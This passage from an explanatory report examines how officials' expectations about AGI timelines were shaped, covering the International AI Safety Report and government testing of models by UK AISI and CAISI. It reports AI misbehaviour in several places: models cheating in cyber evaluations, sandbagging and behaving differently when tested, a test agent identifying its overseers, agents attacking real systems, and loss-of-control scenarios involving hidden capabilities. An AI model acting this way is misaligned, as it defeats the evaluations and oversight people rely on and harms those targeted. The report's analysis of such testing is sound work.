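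### Whether AI approached human reasoning in 2026

If the Commission had a bad source for the date, that would have been a reason to ignore the forecast in May 2025, but whether the forecast was right would still depend on what happened in 2026.

Von der Leyen's claim is too vague to verify. "Reasoning" could mean solving hard problems in mathematics and programming, or it could include the everyday judgement of a manager or a nurse. "Human" could mean an average adult or a leading expert. "Approach" is the vaguest term, because any improvement in AI brings it closer to human reasoning, and she didn't say how close it had to come.

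Von der Leyen was right if her claim meant only that AI would come near human reasoning, and what she forecast for 2026 had arguably happened by the end of 2025. In December 2025, Negele and colleagues reported for RAND Europe and the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, that models were achieving gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad, ranked among the world's best competitive programmers, and had outperformed doctors on some tests of diagnosis. By February 2026, the best public model's time horizon on software tasks was roughly twelve times what it had been a year earlier.

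The scientists' criticism of von der Leyen's claim as "inaccurate" has held up less well than their criticism of it as "unscientific". In November 2025 they objected to the idea that AI was "nearing human reasoning" at all, when there was already a good deal of evidence that it was.

On a demanding reading, "human reasoning" means that an employer could hand over almost any thinking job and expect it done, and the forecast looks too early. Negele and colleagues also described a "jagged frontier", in which models did very well where data was clean and plentiful but failed at things most people find easy. In 2025 some couldn't recognise a fourth stripe added to an Adidas logo, and Claude couldn't reliably run a small vending-machine business. Some of those examples will have dated quickly, but reliability was still a problem in 2026. METR estimated that even the early version of Mythos would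 fail one in five three-hour tasks.

The Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave 2050 as their median date for AGI, assuming it arrives this century. Von der Leyen had cited the same year as an example of how wrong people used to be. The experts weren't contradicting her, because she was talking about human reasoning rather than AGI. But a listener who took the two to mean the same thing would have concluded that nobody serious still said 2050.

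Many listeners probably did take it that way. The post *President of European Commission expects human level AI* cites her words as a sign of how far the political debate had shifted. A commenter read them more cautiously, as a general move towards shorter timelines based on what experts were saying. That seems the fairest reading of her beliefs, and it is close to what her spokesperson said six months later.

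### How the claim travelled, and what followed

Researchers soon cited her claim as evidence. Negele and colleagues quote it in their opening paragraph to show that senior European policymakers now talk openly about short timelines. The Centre for Future Generations' *AI labour shocks* uses it to support the claim that rapid progress had caught senior policymakers off guard. Both uses are legitimate, since she did say it, but a minister's adviser who read an Amodei interview, the budget speech and a think-tank report could count them as three separate sources for a short timeline when all three may trace back to one.

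Negele and colleagues' report is more useful than the speech it quotes because it includes their own analysis. They reviewed about 300 documents, combined existing forecasts with a check on whether shortages of computing power, data or new ideas would stop progress, and concluded that AGI might plausibly arrive between 2030 and 2040, "or potentially earlier". That is later than 2026 but soon enough that governments should plan for it. They found that European institutions had limited awareness of progress at the frontier, and recommended that the Commission president order a report on preparing for AGI. The 73 scientists, who disliked the term AGI, had also asked her to get better evidence.

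The Commission has since moved some way in that direction. Its AI Office convened an Expert Forum on Frontier AI to assess where the technology was heading, according to the European Commission's *AI Office publishes frontier AI expert findings*. The forum's members are publicly listed, so outsiders can at least see whom the Commission is consulting.

Von der Leyen still treated frontier AI as a present concern in her State of the Union address in September 2026. She called for Europe to "pace the frontier" and announced plans to bring the leading American labs together to discuss the risks of more advanced models (Soares and Jahangir, 2026, *What Von der Leyen's State of the Union Means for Europe's Tech*). By then she had many more reasons for concern than a few executives' remarks, so the address is weak evidence of whether those remarks had persuaded her in 2025.

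### Other governments' sources

Some other officials have relied on the same chief executives as von der Leyen. Shrishak and Birhane quote Karsten Wildberger, Germany's digital minister, as saying that machines now surpass humans in intelligence, in a speech in which he endorsed Huang. But Jake Sullivan said he had consulted sceptics and academics as well as the heads of the labs, and Ben Buchanan started from published research. The ICCL picked von der Leyen's sentence because it sounded wrong, so it isn't good evidence of where other governments got their timelines. A random sample of officials' statements about AI might well have better sources.

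The Commission's disclosure named people whose views anyone could look up, but left open what companies had told it in private. The Irish Times (2026) reported that two weeks before the budget speech, the Commission's top civil servant for digital policy had refused to release letters from technology companies to a commissioner, saying that this could "undermine their commercial interests". In one of them, sent on behalf of its chief executive, Amazon said that it was "deeply committed to Europe". The Commission was reluctant to release even a letter as bland as that, so a request for documents is unlikely to reveal what a developer told an official in confidence about when AGI would arrive.

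## The International AI Safety Report

When Ursula von der Leyen said in May 2025 that AI would approach human reasoning the following year, the Commission already had a better source than the executives it later cited. In January, 96 experts had published the first full *International AI Safety Report* (2025), which summarized the scientific evidence on what AI can do, what risks it poses and how technical methods might reduce them. Juha Heikkilä of the Commission's AI Office sat on the advisory panel. The report wouldn't have given her a date, though, because the experts said in it that they disagreed about how fast AI would progress.

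The countries at the Bletchley summit in November 2023 agreed to support the report, with Yoshua Bengio as chair. An interim edition came out in May 2024, before the first full report. Two short updates followed in late 2025, and a second full edition in February 2026. All of them cover general-purpose AI, meaning AI that can do a wide variety of tasks, such as the models behind ChatGPT. The interim edition warned readers not to confuse this with AGI, because general-purpose AI is "a much weaker concept".

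### Who has the last word

Governments choose the report's advisers but don't control its text. For the first edition, thirty countries, the EU and the UN each nominated a member of the advisory panel (Bengio, Mindermann and colleagues, 2024, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)*). The panel helped set the scope and later commented on a full draft. Many members worked for governments. The American member was Saif Khan of the Commerce Department, one of the officials who had pushed for the chip controls with Ben Buchanan.

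A separate group of researchers wrote the text and "collectively had full discretion over its content". Bengio has ultimate responsibility for it, so he has the final say. By contrast, governments approve the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's summaries line by line. Members of Bengio's advisory panel who still objected to a near-final draft could only have their views printed at the back. One member, Ciarán Seoighe of Ireland, did so in 2024.

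The British government published the report, and its AI Safety Institute hosted the secretariat. Bengio wrote that the government had agreed to give the scientists "complete independence". The contributors to the January 2025 edition held very different views. They included Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, who had both signed the extinction statement, and Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, Princeton computer scientists known for criticising exaggerated claims about AI.

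Bengio's team kept companies out of the interim edition "to avoid conflicts of interest". For the 2025 edition it let them comment on drafts, and the reviewers included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft, but not OpenAI. The people weighing the evidence were mostly independent of the developers, but some of the evidence came from the developers themselves. The interim edition's bibliography has an asterisk beside anything that an AI company published, and beside preprints with at least half of their authors at one. Ten of the first twelve entries have an asterisk, and all ten are companies' descriptions of their own models. That proportion is unusually high because the report opens by introducing the models.

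### "Slowly, rapidly, or extremely rapidly"

The interim edition told governments that experts variously thought AI's capabilities might advance "slowly, rapidly, or extremely rapidly". This range was so wide that a minister who expected AGI in 2027 and one who expected it in 2090 could both have found support in it.

The summary also says that some experts think a slowdown is "by far most likely", while others think that extremely rapid progress is "possible or likely". One person could belong to both groups, for example by giving a slowdown a 90% chance and extremely rapid progress a 5% chance. The wording may have been chosen because nearly everyone could accept it, which is common when a document is drafted by consensus.

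The summary contains no probabilities for either outcome and no count of the experts on each side, so a reader couldn't tell an even split from one in which nine-tenths of the field agreed. Some numbers were available, such as the 2047 date from the survey Grace's team had run the previous October. Bengio's team could have included them and described their problems.

Leaving such figures out of a scientific assessment is defensible. On the related question of whether people might lose control of AI, the report argued that expert opinion could offer some guidance but "cannot replace research". It also noted that there is no agreed method for predicting the pace of progress. But officials had to base their plans on some assumption, and without figures from scientists they were likely to use those of chief executives.

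The report's chapter on capabilities attributes the disagreement to how researchers interpret the progress already made. Some thought that models had become meaningfully better at understanding and reasoning. On this view, much more compute and perhaps some moderate new ideas could lead to AI at or above human level on most cognitive tasks.

The sceptics thought that models lacked essential parts of intelligence, such as common sense, causal reasoning, the ability to generalise from a few examples and a flexible internal picture of the world. They didn't think more compute would supply these, so they expected progress to depend on breakthroughs, which are unpredictable and could take many years.

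Bengio's team added that the two views could be compatible. Models reasoned less well than most people but were improving with each generation, and many researchers were looking for ways to make them reason more deliberately. Officials therefore knew to watch for advances in reasoning, and OpenAI announced its first reasoning model four months later.

The interim edition also included a projection that officials could check. If trends continued, by the end of 2026 developers would train some models with 40 to 100 times as much compute as the largest models of 2023. Compute had been growing about fourfold a year, which gives a factor of 64 over three years. With better methods, developers would also use the compute 3 to 20 times more efficiently. Multiplying the two ranges, as Leopold Aschenbrenner did with his own figures a month later, gives a 120-fold to 2,000-fold increase in effective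 compute.

The compute part of the projection now looks a little high, since the largest known training run used about 25 times as much compute as GPT-4. But Epoch AI's index of capabilities has risen nearly twice as fast since April 2024 as it did before, so an official who followed only the compute projection would have misjudged the pace of AI progress.

### After o3

Work on the first full edition ended on 5 December 2024. Its key findings kept the old range, in which advances in the coming months and years "could be anything" from slow to extremely rapid. Before the report came out, OpenAI announced test results for a new reasoning model, o3, and Bengio added a note about them at the front.

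In his note, Bengio wrote that o3 had made a breakthrough on a test of abstract reasoning that many experts, "including myself", had until recently thought out of reach. He took the results as evidence that the pace of progress "may remain high or even accelerate". The note leans towards the faster end of the range, while the report's main text does not. It is also a rare case of a leading scientist admitting, on a known date, that a model had surprised him.

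The note shows how much even this process depended on developers. The most important new evidence on timing in a report for 30 governments was a set of scores that OpenAI had chosen to announce for o3, a model it had not released. Bengio acknowledged that there was no public information about how well o3 did real work.

In the foreword to the first update, *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), Bengio wrote that AI was moving "too quickly for a single yearly publication to keep pace". He reported that new training techniques had enabled models to reason step by step and to work on their own for longer. The disagreement in the interim edition had depended partly on these two abilities. The update came out on 15 October 2025, and a second one, on managing risks, followed on 25 November, according to PR Newswire's *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released* (2025).

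The second full edition came out on 3 February 2026, in time for a summit in India (PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026)). *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) again lists Hinton and Russell as well as Kapoor and Narayanan among the contributors. According to Bengio's website, the advisory panel now had nominees from 29 countries, and the experts still had full discretion over the content. When the report came out, Bengio advised preparing for all the plausible scenarios, and he still did not tell governments which one to expect.

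### What British officials kept and what they dropped

Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, spoke at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025, about two weeks after the first full edition came out. He had co-signed a foreword saying that experts continued to disagree about AI's trajectory. According to the government's text, *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, he told the audience that Bengio's report "warns us" to consider the possibility of risks from AI models themselves, not only from people who misuse them. He added that nobody yet knew the full extent of these risks.

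Kyle told his listeners that scientists had issued a warning, and he conveyed the uncertainty, but he did not mention that some of the field found the danger implausible.

His best-known line, that losing control of advanced AI and "particularly" of AGI would be "catastrophic", came a little later in the speech. ControlAI now quotes it to lawmakers. Kyle did not attribute it to the report, and it is stronger than what Bengio's team had written the year before. The interim edition notes that an irreversible loss of control "is not necessarily catastrophic", since computer viruses have spread uncontrollably for decades without bringing down the internet. (Kyle was talking about more powerful systems than the writers had in mind there, so the two statements can both be true.)

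Kyle gave no date for AGI and no probability of losing control of it. He was firmer about the near future, calling it "almost certain" that the capabilities most relevant to national security would keep improving. He based this on research by the AI Safety Institute, which he renamed the AI Security Institute in the same speech. The government's own testers may therefore have affected his expectations more than the international report did. Without earlier statements to compare it with, the speech doesn't show whether the testers or the report changed his mind.

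The House of Lords Library was more careful in its briefing for a debate on 8 January 2026, which a Conservative peer had requested after the head of MI5 spoke of future AI systems that might evade human control. The librarians took much of their explanation from the 2025 edition. They described how people might lose control passively, by trusting automated decisions too much or being unable to follow them, and how an AI system might actively undermine control, for example by hiding what it can do. They told peers that AI could not yet undermine human control and that experts disagreed about "when, if ever", this would become a significant risk.

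The Library's summary is faithful, but it has the same gap as the original, so peers still didn't learn how many experts expected the risk soon. The same briefing quotes Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, who had told the Commons that many experts took the loss of control seriously. He was right, but he didn't mention, as the Library did, that other experts did not.

These officials used the report to argue that the government should take the risk of losing control of AI seriously, but none of them used it to claim that AGI was near. A range as wide as "slowly" to "extremely rapidly" can justify preparation without changing when anyone expects AGI to arrive.

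### Two criticisms of the report

A sceptic could object that the report lends authority to speculative risks. It lists loss of control alongside fraud and biased hiring, for which there is plenty of evidence, and 30 governments helped to produce the list. Seoighe made a related but milder objection in the interim edition. He found the tone "excessively negative" and feared that policymakers would think the outlook bleak whatever they did.

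The International AI Safety Report had partly anticipated this. It explained that it deliberately focused on risks and was not meant to weigh them against AI's benefits. It called the likelihood of losing control "highly contentious" and stated that current systems lacked the abilities to pose this risk. In his note on o3, Bengio answered more generally that policymakers will often have to act on imminent advances without a large body of evidence.

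These answers are good defenses of the text, but they don't prevent a minister from repeating the warning without the label, as Kyle did. The evidence is also somewhat circular, because the interim edition's discussion of losing control cites the 2023 extinction statement, which Bengio had signed, as one piece of evidence. The interim edition does acknowledge that the statement doesn't mention losing control.

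*AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), a response to the first full edition, instead faults the chapter on reducing risks for concentrating on technical methods. It cites the report's own finding that tests often misjudge what AI can do because test conditions differ from the real world. That finding also matters for timelines, because AGI will look closer than it is if tests overstate what models can do at work, and further away if tests understate it.

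The other main criticism is that a document that needs 96 people to agree will always be behind the technology. The o3 episode supported this criticism within weeks. Bengio responded with shorter updates, which cut the wait for new findings from a year to several months. However, publishing more often doesn't help experts agree, and a shorter document has less room to explain their disagreements.

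### The United Nations panel

The UN General Assembly created its own scientific panel on AI in August 2025, with 40 members who serve in a personal capacity. Bengio also chairs this panel, jointly with the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa. In its preliminary report of July 2026, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) listed larger models and early agents as possible developments in the short term, AI capable of causal reasoning in the medium term, and "self-improving agents" and an exponential acceleration of the technology in the long term. It gave no years for any of these terms.

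The panel's mandate was to document scientific disagreements as well as consensus, but its section on trajectories has little about who disagrees. The section's main takeaway is that AI is advancing towards, "ultimately, self-improving systems". Many of the sceptics in the 2024 report would probably have disputed that. The panel therefore seems more certain than Bengio's first team about the direction of AI, but it is no more specific about the timing.

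The report's closest thing to a forecast was a trend in the length of software tasks that the best systems can complete. That length had been doubling every four to seven months, and at that rate AI would "soon" handle tasks that take programmers days or weeks. The panel didn't define "soon", but Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon of about 12 hours in February 2026 allows a rough estimate. A 40-hour week is 1.7 doublings longer, so at the same rate models would reach it in seven to twelve months, between September 2026 and February 2027.

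The panel reported economic forecasts from a survey of experts. The median forecast was that AI would contribute about 1.2% a year to US productivity growth by 2030, or nearly 2% if AI progressed rapidly. The panel could also have reported survey forecasts of when human-level AI will arrive. It could still do so in its first comprehensive report, which is due in 2027 according to the panel's launch announcement.

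The panel has responded to events faster than the yearly reports have. On 21 September 2026 it published a brief on the July attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face. According to the press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the brief does not predict a severe loss of control, but does not treat the uncertainty as reassuring.

Two days later Bengio addressed the Security Council in his own name and hedged much less. He told its members that they faced "an unprecedented threat" and that companies had "no convincing technical solutions" to the risks they admitted, according to *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*. An official who cites Bengio might therefore mean either what he reports as chairman, that experts disagree, or his own settled view. The European Commission named him in 2025 as a source for von der Leyen's forecast,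 and the published accounts of its answer don't make clear which it meant.

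## Government testing of developers' capability claims

Yoshua Bengio had to rely on OpenAI's own announcement for o3's scores, but by then two governments had staff who could run unreleased models themselves. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) grew out of Rishi Sunak's taskforce. In December 2024, it and its American counterpart published a joint pre-release test of o1, an earlier OpenAI model, according to UK AISI. The American body, part of the Commerce Department, is now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

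The two institutes are the best check officials have on what developers say their current models can do. They are much less help in predicting when AGI will arrive, and they need developers' cooperation to test most of the best models.

### How a government test works

A closed model, unlike an open-weight one that anyone can download, stays on its developer's computers, so testing it before release requires the developer's permission. On 5 May 2026 CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that cover tests before and after release, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026). Developers may supply versions with reduced safeguards or none. Such versions are useful because a model that refuses to help with hacking scores zero on a hacking test even if it is capable of it. CAISI already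 had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI from 2024. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI* reports that CAISI had renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities.

The testers then choose or write tasks. For biology and chemistry, UK AISI wrote two sets of more than 280 open-ended questions each, on subjects such as designing experiments. It keeps the questions private, so the answers are unlikely to be in a model's training data. For hacking, the institute uses "capture-the-flag" challenges, in which a model must exploit a weakness to find a hidden piece of text, and "cyber ranges", simulated networks that take many steps to attack.

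To interpret models' scores, testers compare them with people's. Specialists with PhDs or equivalent experience scored 38% on UK AISI's biology questions and 48% on its chemistry questions. The institute reports that models now outperform these experts by up to 60%, which could easily be misread as a lead of 60 percentage points. The figure is relative to the experts' score, so in biology it means about 61% against 38%.

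Elicitation is the effort to get a model's best performance, for example by giving it better instructions, more tools or more tokens. UK AISI spent two weeks improving the software around one model and raised its success rate on a set of hacking tasks by nearly 10 percentage points, without changing the model itself. A low score may therefore reflect too little elicitation.

Scoring is mostly automatic, with language models grading some of the written answers. UK AISI usually runs each task ten times and averages the success rates. It calculates the standard error as

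s / √n

where s is the spread of success rates between tasks and n is the number of tasks. This shows roughly how much the average would move if the testers had picked other tasks of the same kind, but not whether those tasks resemble real work.

Models can also distort the scores. In July 2026 UK AISI said it had found cheating in all of its cyber evaluations, which, if undetected, would make models look more capable than they are. A model could also do badly on purpose, which is called sandbagging. The institute searched more than 2,700 records of past tests and found no model reasoning openly about sandbagging, though a few noticed that they were being tested and behaved differently.

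For its first two years, UK AISI shared its test results mainly within government and with AI companies, according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. Officials therefore had evidence that the public couldn't examine, and it's hard to know now what they concluded from it.

### Two years of results without names

UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, covers tests of more than 30 systems. In late 2023, the best models completed less than 5% of software tasks that would take a person at least an hour, but by mid-2025 they completed more than 40%. The length of hacking tasks that models could complete half the time grew from under ten minutes in early 2023 to over an hour by mid-2025.

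Models' success rate on tasks related to self-replication, in which an AI copies itself onto other computers, rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025. But these were simplified tasks, such as buying computing power from a cloud provider, and models still struggled with the later stages. The institute thought they were unlikely to replicate themselves in real conditions. Models also had trouble designing a plasmid, a ring of DNA used in genetic engineering, from start to finish.

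The report doesn't name models or companies, so nobody can use it to check a particular developer's claim. It confirms the industry's general claim that AI is improving fast, but weakens any claim that safeguards reliably stop misuse, because UK AISI's testers got around the safeguards of every system they tried. However, the time an expert needed to do so rose from 10 minutes to more than 7 hours between two systems released six months apart.

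UK AISI's staff wrote that it was "plausible that in the coming years" the trend might lead to AGI, which they defined as AI that matches or surpasses people at most cognitive tasks. They gave no probability and warned readers not to treat the report as a forecast. Still, a government's own testers considered it plausible that AGI would arrive much sooner than "at least decades". But this was a judgement the institute added to its results, since none of the tests measures performance across most cognitive tasks.

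UK AISI promised regular editions, but its online publications list still showed no second one in late October 2026. It has instead published results for individual, named models.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and considered it so dangerous that it launched an initiative costing more than $100 million to secure important software, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped*. Sceptics suspected that Anthropic was exaggerating. UK AISI had tested the model before deployment, so officials didn't have to rely on the word of either the company or its critics.

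According to UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the model succeeded in 73% of its attempts at expert-level capture-the-flag tasks. No model had completed any task at that level before April 2025. The institute gave the model five attempts at each task, of up to 50 million tokens each.

The harder test was "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, which would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts. With so few attempts, its true success rate could be from about 7% to 65%. The average number of steps completed is more informative. Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

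These results confirmed Anthropic's claim that the model was a big advance in hacking, but didn't confirm that it threatened well-protected organisations, because the simulated network had no defenders and the model could set off alarms without penalty. UK AISI concluded only that it could attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable" business systems once it had access to the network. The journalist Tom Quinn reasonably inferred that it was still unclear whether the model threatened better-protected organisations.

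Digital Today reported that in a later UK AISI test, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 averaged 71.4% on the hardest tasks and Anthropic's Mythos Preview averaged 68.6%. The three-point lead probably means little, since Mythos Preview's own score had been 73% in the earlier evaluation, but Anthropic's model was clearly no longer well ahead of every other model.

Anthropic then gave the institute a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts. It also completed a second simulated attack, which the earlier version had failed to complete, in 3 of 10 attempts. An official who had read only the April results was out of date within about a month, and might not have known it because the model's name had not changed.

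### DeepSeek V4 Pro

CAISI could test DeepSeek V4 Pro without permission because the Chinese developer had published the model's weights. CAISI (2026) ran the model on chips in the cloud and compared it with American models on nine benchmarks in hacking, software, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics.

CAISI combined the results with a method from educational testing, which treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. The chance that a model of ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ is

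1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

and the analysts find the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results. They then convert ability to a scale on which every 200 points triple the odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 scored 800 and the best American model, GPT-5.5, scored 1,260. On a task where DeepSeek V4 had an even chance, GPT-5.5 would therefore succeed about 93% of the time. DeepSeek's model came closest to GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier.

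The government's estimate that V4 was eight months behind was less favorable than DeepSeek's own results. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, V4 looked about as good as American models that were only two months old. But CFR's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* points out that DeepSeek acknowledged trailing the frontier by "approximately 3 to 6 months". DeepSeek and the government therefore disagreed by less than the benchmarks suggested.

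How DeepSeek V4 compared with Claude Opus 4.6 depended largely on the choice of tests. DeepSeek V4 scored 90% to Opus's 91% on a well-known set of science questions and beat it on three mathematics tests. On PortBench, a programming test that CAISI had built and kept private, it scored 44% to Opus's 60%. DeepSeek may have tuned its model to the public tests, or the private ones may measure abilities it had neglected. CAISI had committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results, and it reproduced DeepSeek's reported score on the science questions to check that it had set the model up properly.

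CAISI wasn't a neutral party, though, because its superiors would welcome a finding that China lags. Its job includes helping to "secure and advance American leadership in AI", and Trump's AI Action Plan directed it to evaluate Chinese models, according to CAISI's account of its first DeepSeek test. The British institute later tested the same model, DeepSeek V4, on hacking alone. It found that V4 and another Chinese model, GLM-5.2, performed like closed models released four to seven months before them. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. The two estimates cover different skills, so they don't contradict each other, but officials could cite whichever one supported the view of China's lag they preferred.

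### From test scores to a timeline

A test measures what a model can do now on selected tasks. Using the results to predict when AGI will arrive requires assumptions about how fast scores will rise and what score would count as AGI. UK AISI has studied the rate of improvement, but only for hacking.

UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing* (2026) applied METR's time-horizon method to hacking, at an 80% success rate, and fitted an exponential curve to the best models' results. The institute timed experts on more than a third of the tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest. In November 2025 it estimated that the horizon was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months for the period since late 2024. When any one model was left out, the estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

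A small calculation shows how quickly even the faster trend went wrong. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025, could manage 16-minute tasks. If the length doubles every 4.7 months, then after t months it is

16 × 2^(t / 4.7) minutes

and reaches eight hours after about 23 months, in the late summer of 2027. But by May 2026 Mythos Preview was completing all six of the institute's tasks of eight hours or more on every attempt. Six tasks aren't many, and the institute had few human times for them, but the model was plainly far ahead of the trend.

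UK AISI had also limited each attempt to 2.5 million tokens so that it could compare old models with new ones. Without the limit, recent models succeeded so often that it couldn't calculate their time horizons. Like METR, UK AISI needs harder tasks, and until it has them, its graph will be least reliable for the newest models.

UK AISI's staff wrote that they couldn't tell whether the two new models marked a faster trend or a one-off jump, and that the evidence doesn't show when AI will reach "any particular capability threshold". Still, a run of results above the trend is a decent reason to expect AGI somewhat sooner.

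### Independence from developers

Access to closed models is voluntary in both countries. UK AISI describes its work with Anthropic and OpenAI as voluntary, and it also has research partnerships with Google DeepMind and Microsoft. Developers decide which version of a model to share, when to share it, and how much technical access to give. UK AISI often can't fine-tune a model (train it further for a particular task), so it may underestimate what a determined attacker could do.

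An institute that publishes an embarrassing result might lose its access. UK AISI has still published many findings that are unflattering to developers. In September 2026, for example, it reported that in simulations OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks on software suppliers more often than the company's earlier models had.

UK AISI is also linked to developers through its staff, and had recruited leaders from DeepMind by early 2024. Testing frontier models would be difficult without hiring people who had worked on them. Some testers may be reluctant to offend a future employer, but the published results don't show any obvious sign of this.

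Models that companies keep for internal use are a bigger problem for estimating timelines. An institute can test an unreleased model only if the developer provides it, and the public results don't show how many such models the institutes never saw. UK AISI has had some internal access, since it has stress-tested some of the systems that companies use to monitor AI internally. But officials who rely on its tests of released models lack much the same information about internal models as those who rely on METR's graph.

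In other respects the institutes are much more independent than most of the sources officials have used. They write many of their own tasks, and they run the models and analyse the results themselves. UK AISI can also draw on the National Cyber Security Centre, the part of British intelligence that advises on computer security. A developer's chief executive can choose what to tell a prime minister, but he can't shape those parts of the testing in the same way.

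The institutes' secure test environments have been less secure than they hoped. In April 2026 UK AISI put an open-source AI agent in a sealed environment. Despite precautions, the agent worked out the institute's name and inferred the identity of a staff member. After a more serious incident that summer, in which agents under test acted against real people and organisations, the institute tightened its security and said in October that it had more to do. These security failures are dangerous, and a model that can tell who is testing it may also behave differently in the test.

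### Independence from the White House

In June 2026 US officials told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while they carried out an executive order on advanced AI, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which cites the Wall Street Journal. Trump had signed the order on 2 June, and it gave roles to the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency. Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, wrote to the White House to ask about the reports and to urge that CAISI be free to publish (Office of Senator Budd, 2026).

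During the pause, in late July, CAISI and UK AISI still published a joint test of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot. In August Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman from California, complained that CAISI had no permanent director. Khanna (2026) cited press reports that the White House had abruptly removed two CAISI leaders, Collin Burns and Chris Fall. In May Fall, then the newly appointed director, had called "independent, rigorous measurement science" essential to understanding AI. Khanna also asked why CAISI had taken down documents about its testing agreements with companies.

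In their foreword to the survey by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force lieutenant general, and Philip Reiner, who runs the Institute for Security and Technology, write that the government still lacks "dedicated, independent capacity" to test AI systems, a gap that the Pentagon spent years trying to close in its early AI efforts. They want that capacity both inside and outside government, and they would fund it ahead of the race to build more capable models.

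Shanahan and Reiner's claim is too strong if read literally, since CAISI is dedicated to testing and its DeepSeek report was careful work. The claim is more defensible if "independent" includes being free to publish unwelcome results and keep the same leaders for more than a few months. Testing military systems is also a much larger job than running CAISI's benchmarks, because someone has to test how a model performs as part of a weapon or a command network.

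### What officials did with the results

The British government said in its *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* that it would use the Trends Report to "inform policy decisions", but it didn't name any. Peter Kyle had at least cited the institute's research in his Munich speech.

The clearest practical use of the tests was in computer security. After getting its Mythos results, UK AISI advised organisations to install updates, control access and keep proper logs, and directed them to the National Cyber Security Centre's scheme for basic protection. The centre also published advice on using AI to find weaknesses in software. It works closely with UK AISI, so the tests probably influenced that advice, though Anthropic's announcement alone could have prompted much the same advice.

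Politicians in Washington used the Kimi K3 results to support opposite points. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that the Chinese model completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in the attack "The Last Ones", against 28.5 for the most capable American models. Kimi K3 finished the attack once in ten attempts, and its safeguards didn't stop it from trying. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, presented the results as proof of America's lead. Khanna cited the weak safeguards when he questioned Lutnick's department about the state of CAISI. Both findings were real, but neither bears on when AGI will arrive.

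The White House also prepared voluntary tests of how well the most advanced American models can hack, and finalised them on or shortly before 3 August. Rozen's *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (2026) reported that this came days after Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their AI tools had breached other companies' systems. Trump had ordered the work in June, so the disclosures can't have prompted it, and there is no sign that a CAISI result did either. The White House didn't immediately explain what the tests would measure or how it would report the results. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that it still hadn't published the framework on 10 September.

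## DeepSeek, Mythos and the incidents of 2026

A capability shock is a model release or incident that makes many officials revise their expectations within weeks. Three came after the ChatGPT period: the release of R1 by the Chinese company DeepSeek in January 2025, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, and disclosures that summer that AI agents had acted against real computer systems during tests. Any of them could have led an official to expect AGI sooner, worry more about existing models, or think differently about a rival country. In public, officials talked mostly about present dangers and rivals, and hardly ever gave a date for AGI.

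### DeepSeek R1

DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model, on 20 January 2025, the day Donald Trump returned to office. R1 roughly matched OpenAI's o1 in mathematics, and anyone could download it.

DeepSeek's paper on R1 also explained how to make such a model. The company took an ordinary language model and trained it by reinforcement learning, rewarding correct answers to problems that a computer could check. An experimental version called R1-Zero was trained without human-written examples of reasoning, yet its score on a difficult American school mathematics contest rose from about 16% to 71% during training. OpenAI had kept its own method secret, so this explanation mattered more for timelines than anything else in the paper, because it showed every developer that a fairly simple method worked.

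The press paid more attention to the cost. The figure of about $5.6 million came from DeepSeek's report on V3, the model underneath R1. DeepSeek had used 2.788 million chip-hours and assumed a rental price of $2 an hour, which gives $5.576 million. The company said that this left out earlier research and failed experiments. Dario Amodei wrote that month that V3 was roughly in line with the existing fall in costs. He was defending his own company and arguing for tighter chip controls on a competitor, but he was right that the headlines had wrongly compared DeepSeek's figure with American developers' whole budgets.

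On 27 January Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value. Trump called R1 "a wake-up call for our industries" the same day, and added that cheaper AI would be a good thing. He had already described China as a competitor on 21 January, when he announced the $500 billion Stargate data-centre project, and had signed an order on 23 January to sustain American dominance in AI. Howard Lutnick, his nominee for commerce secretary, told senators on 29 January that DeepSeek had found ways round the American chip controls.

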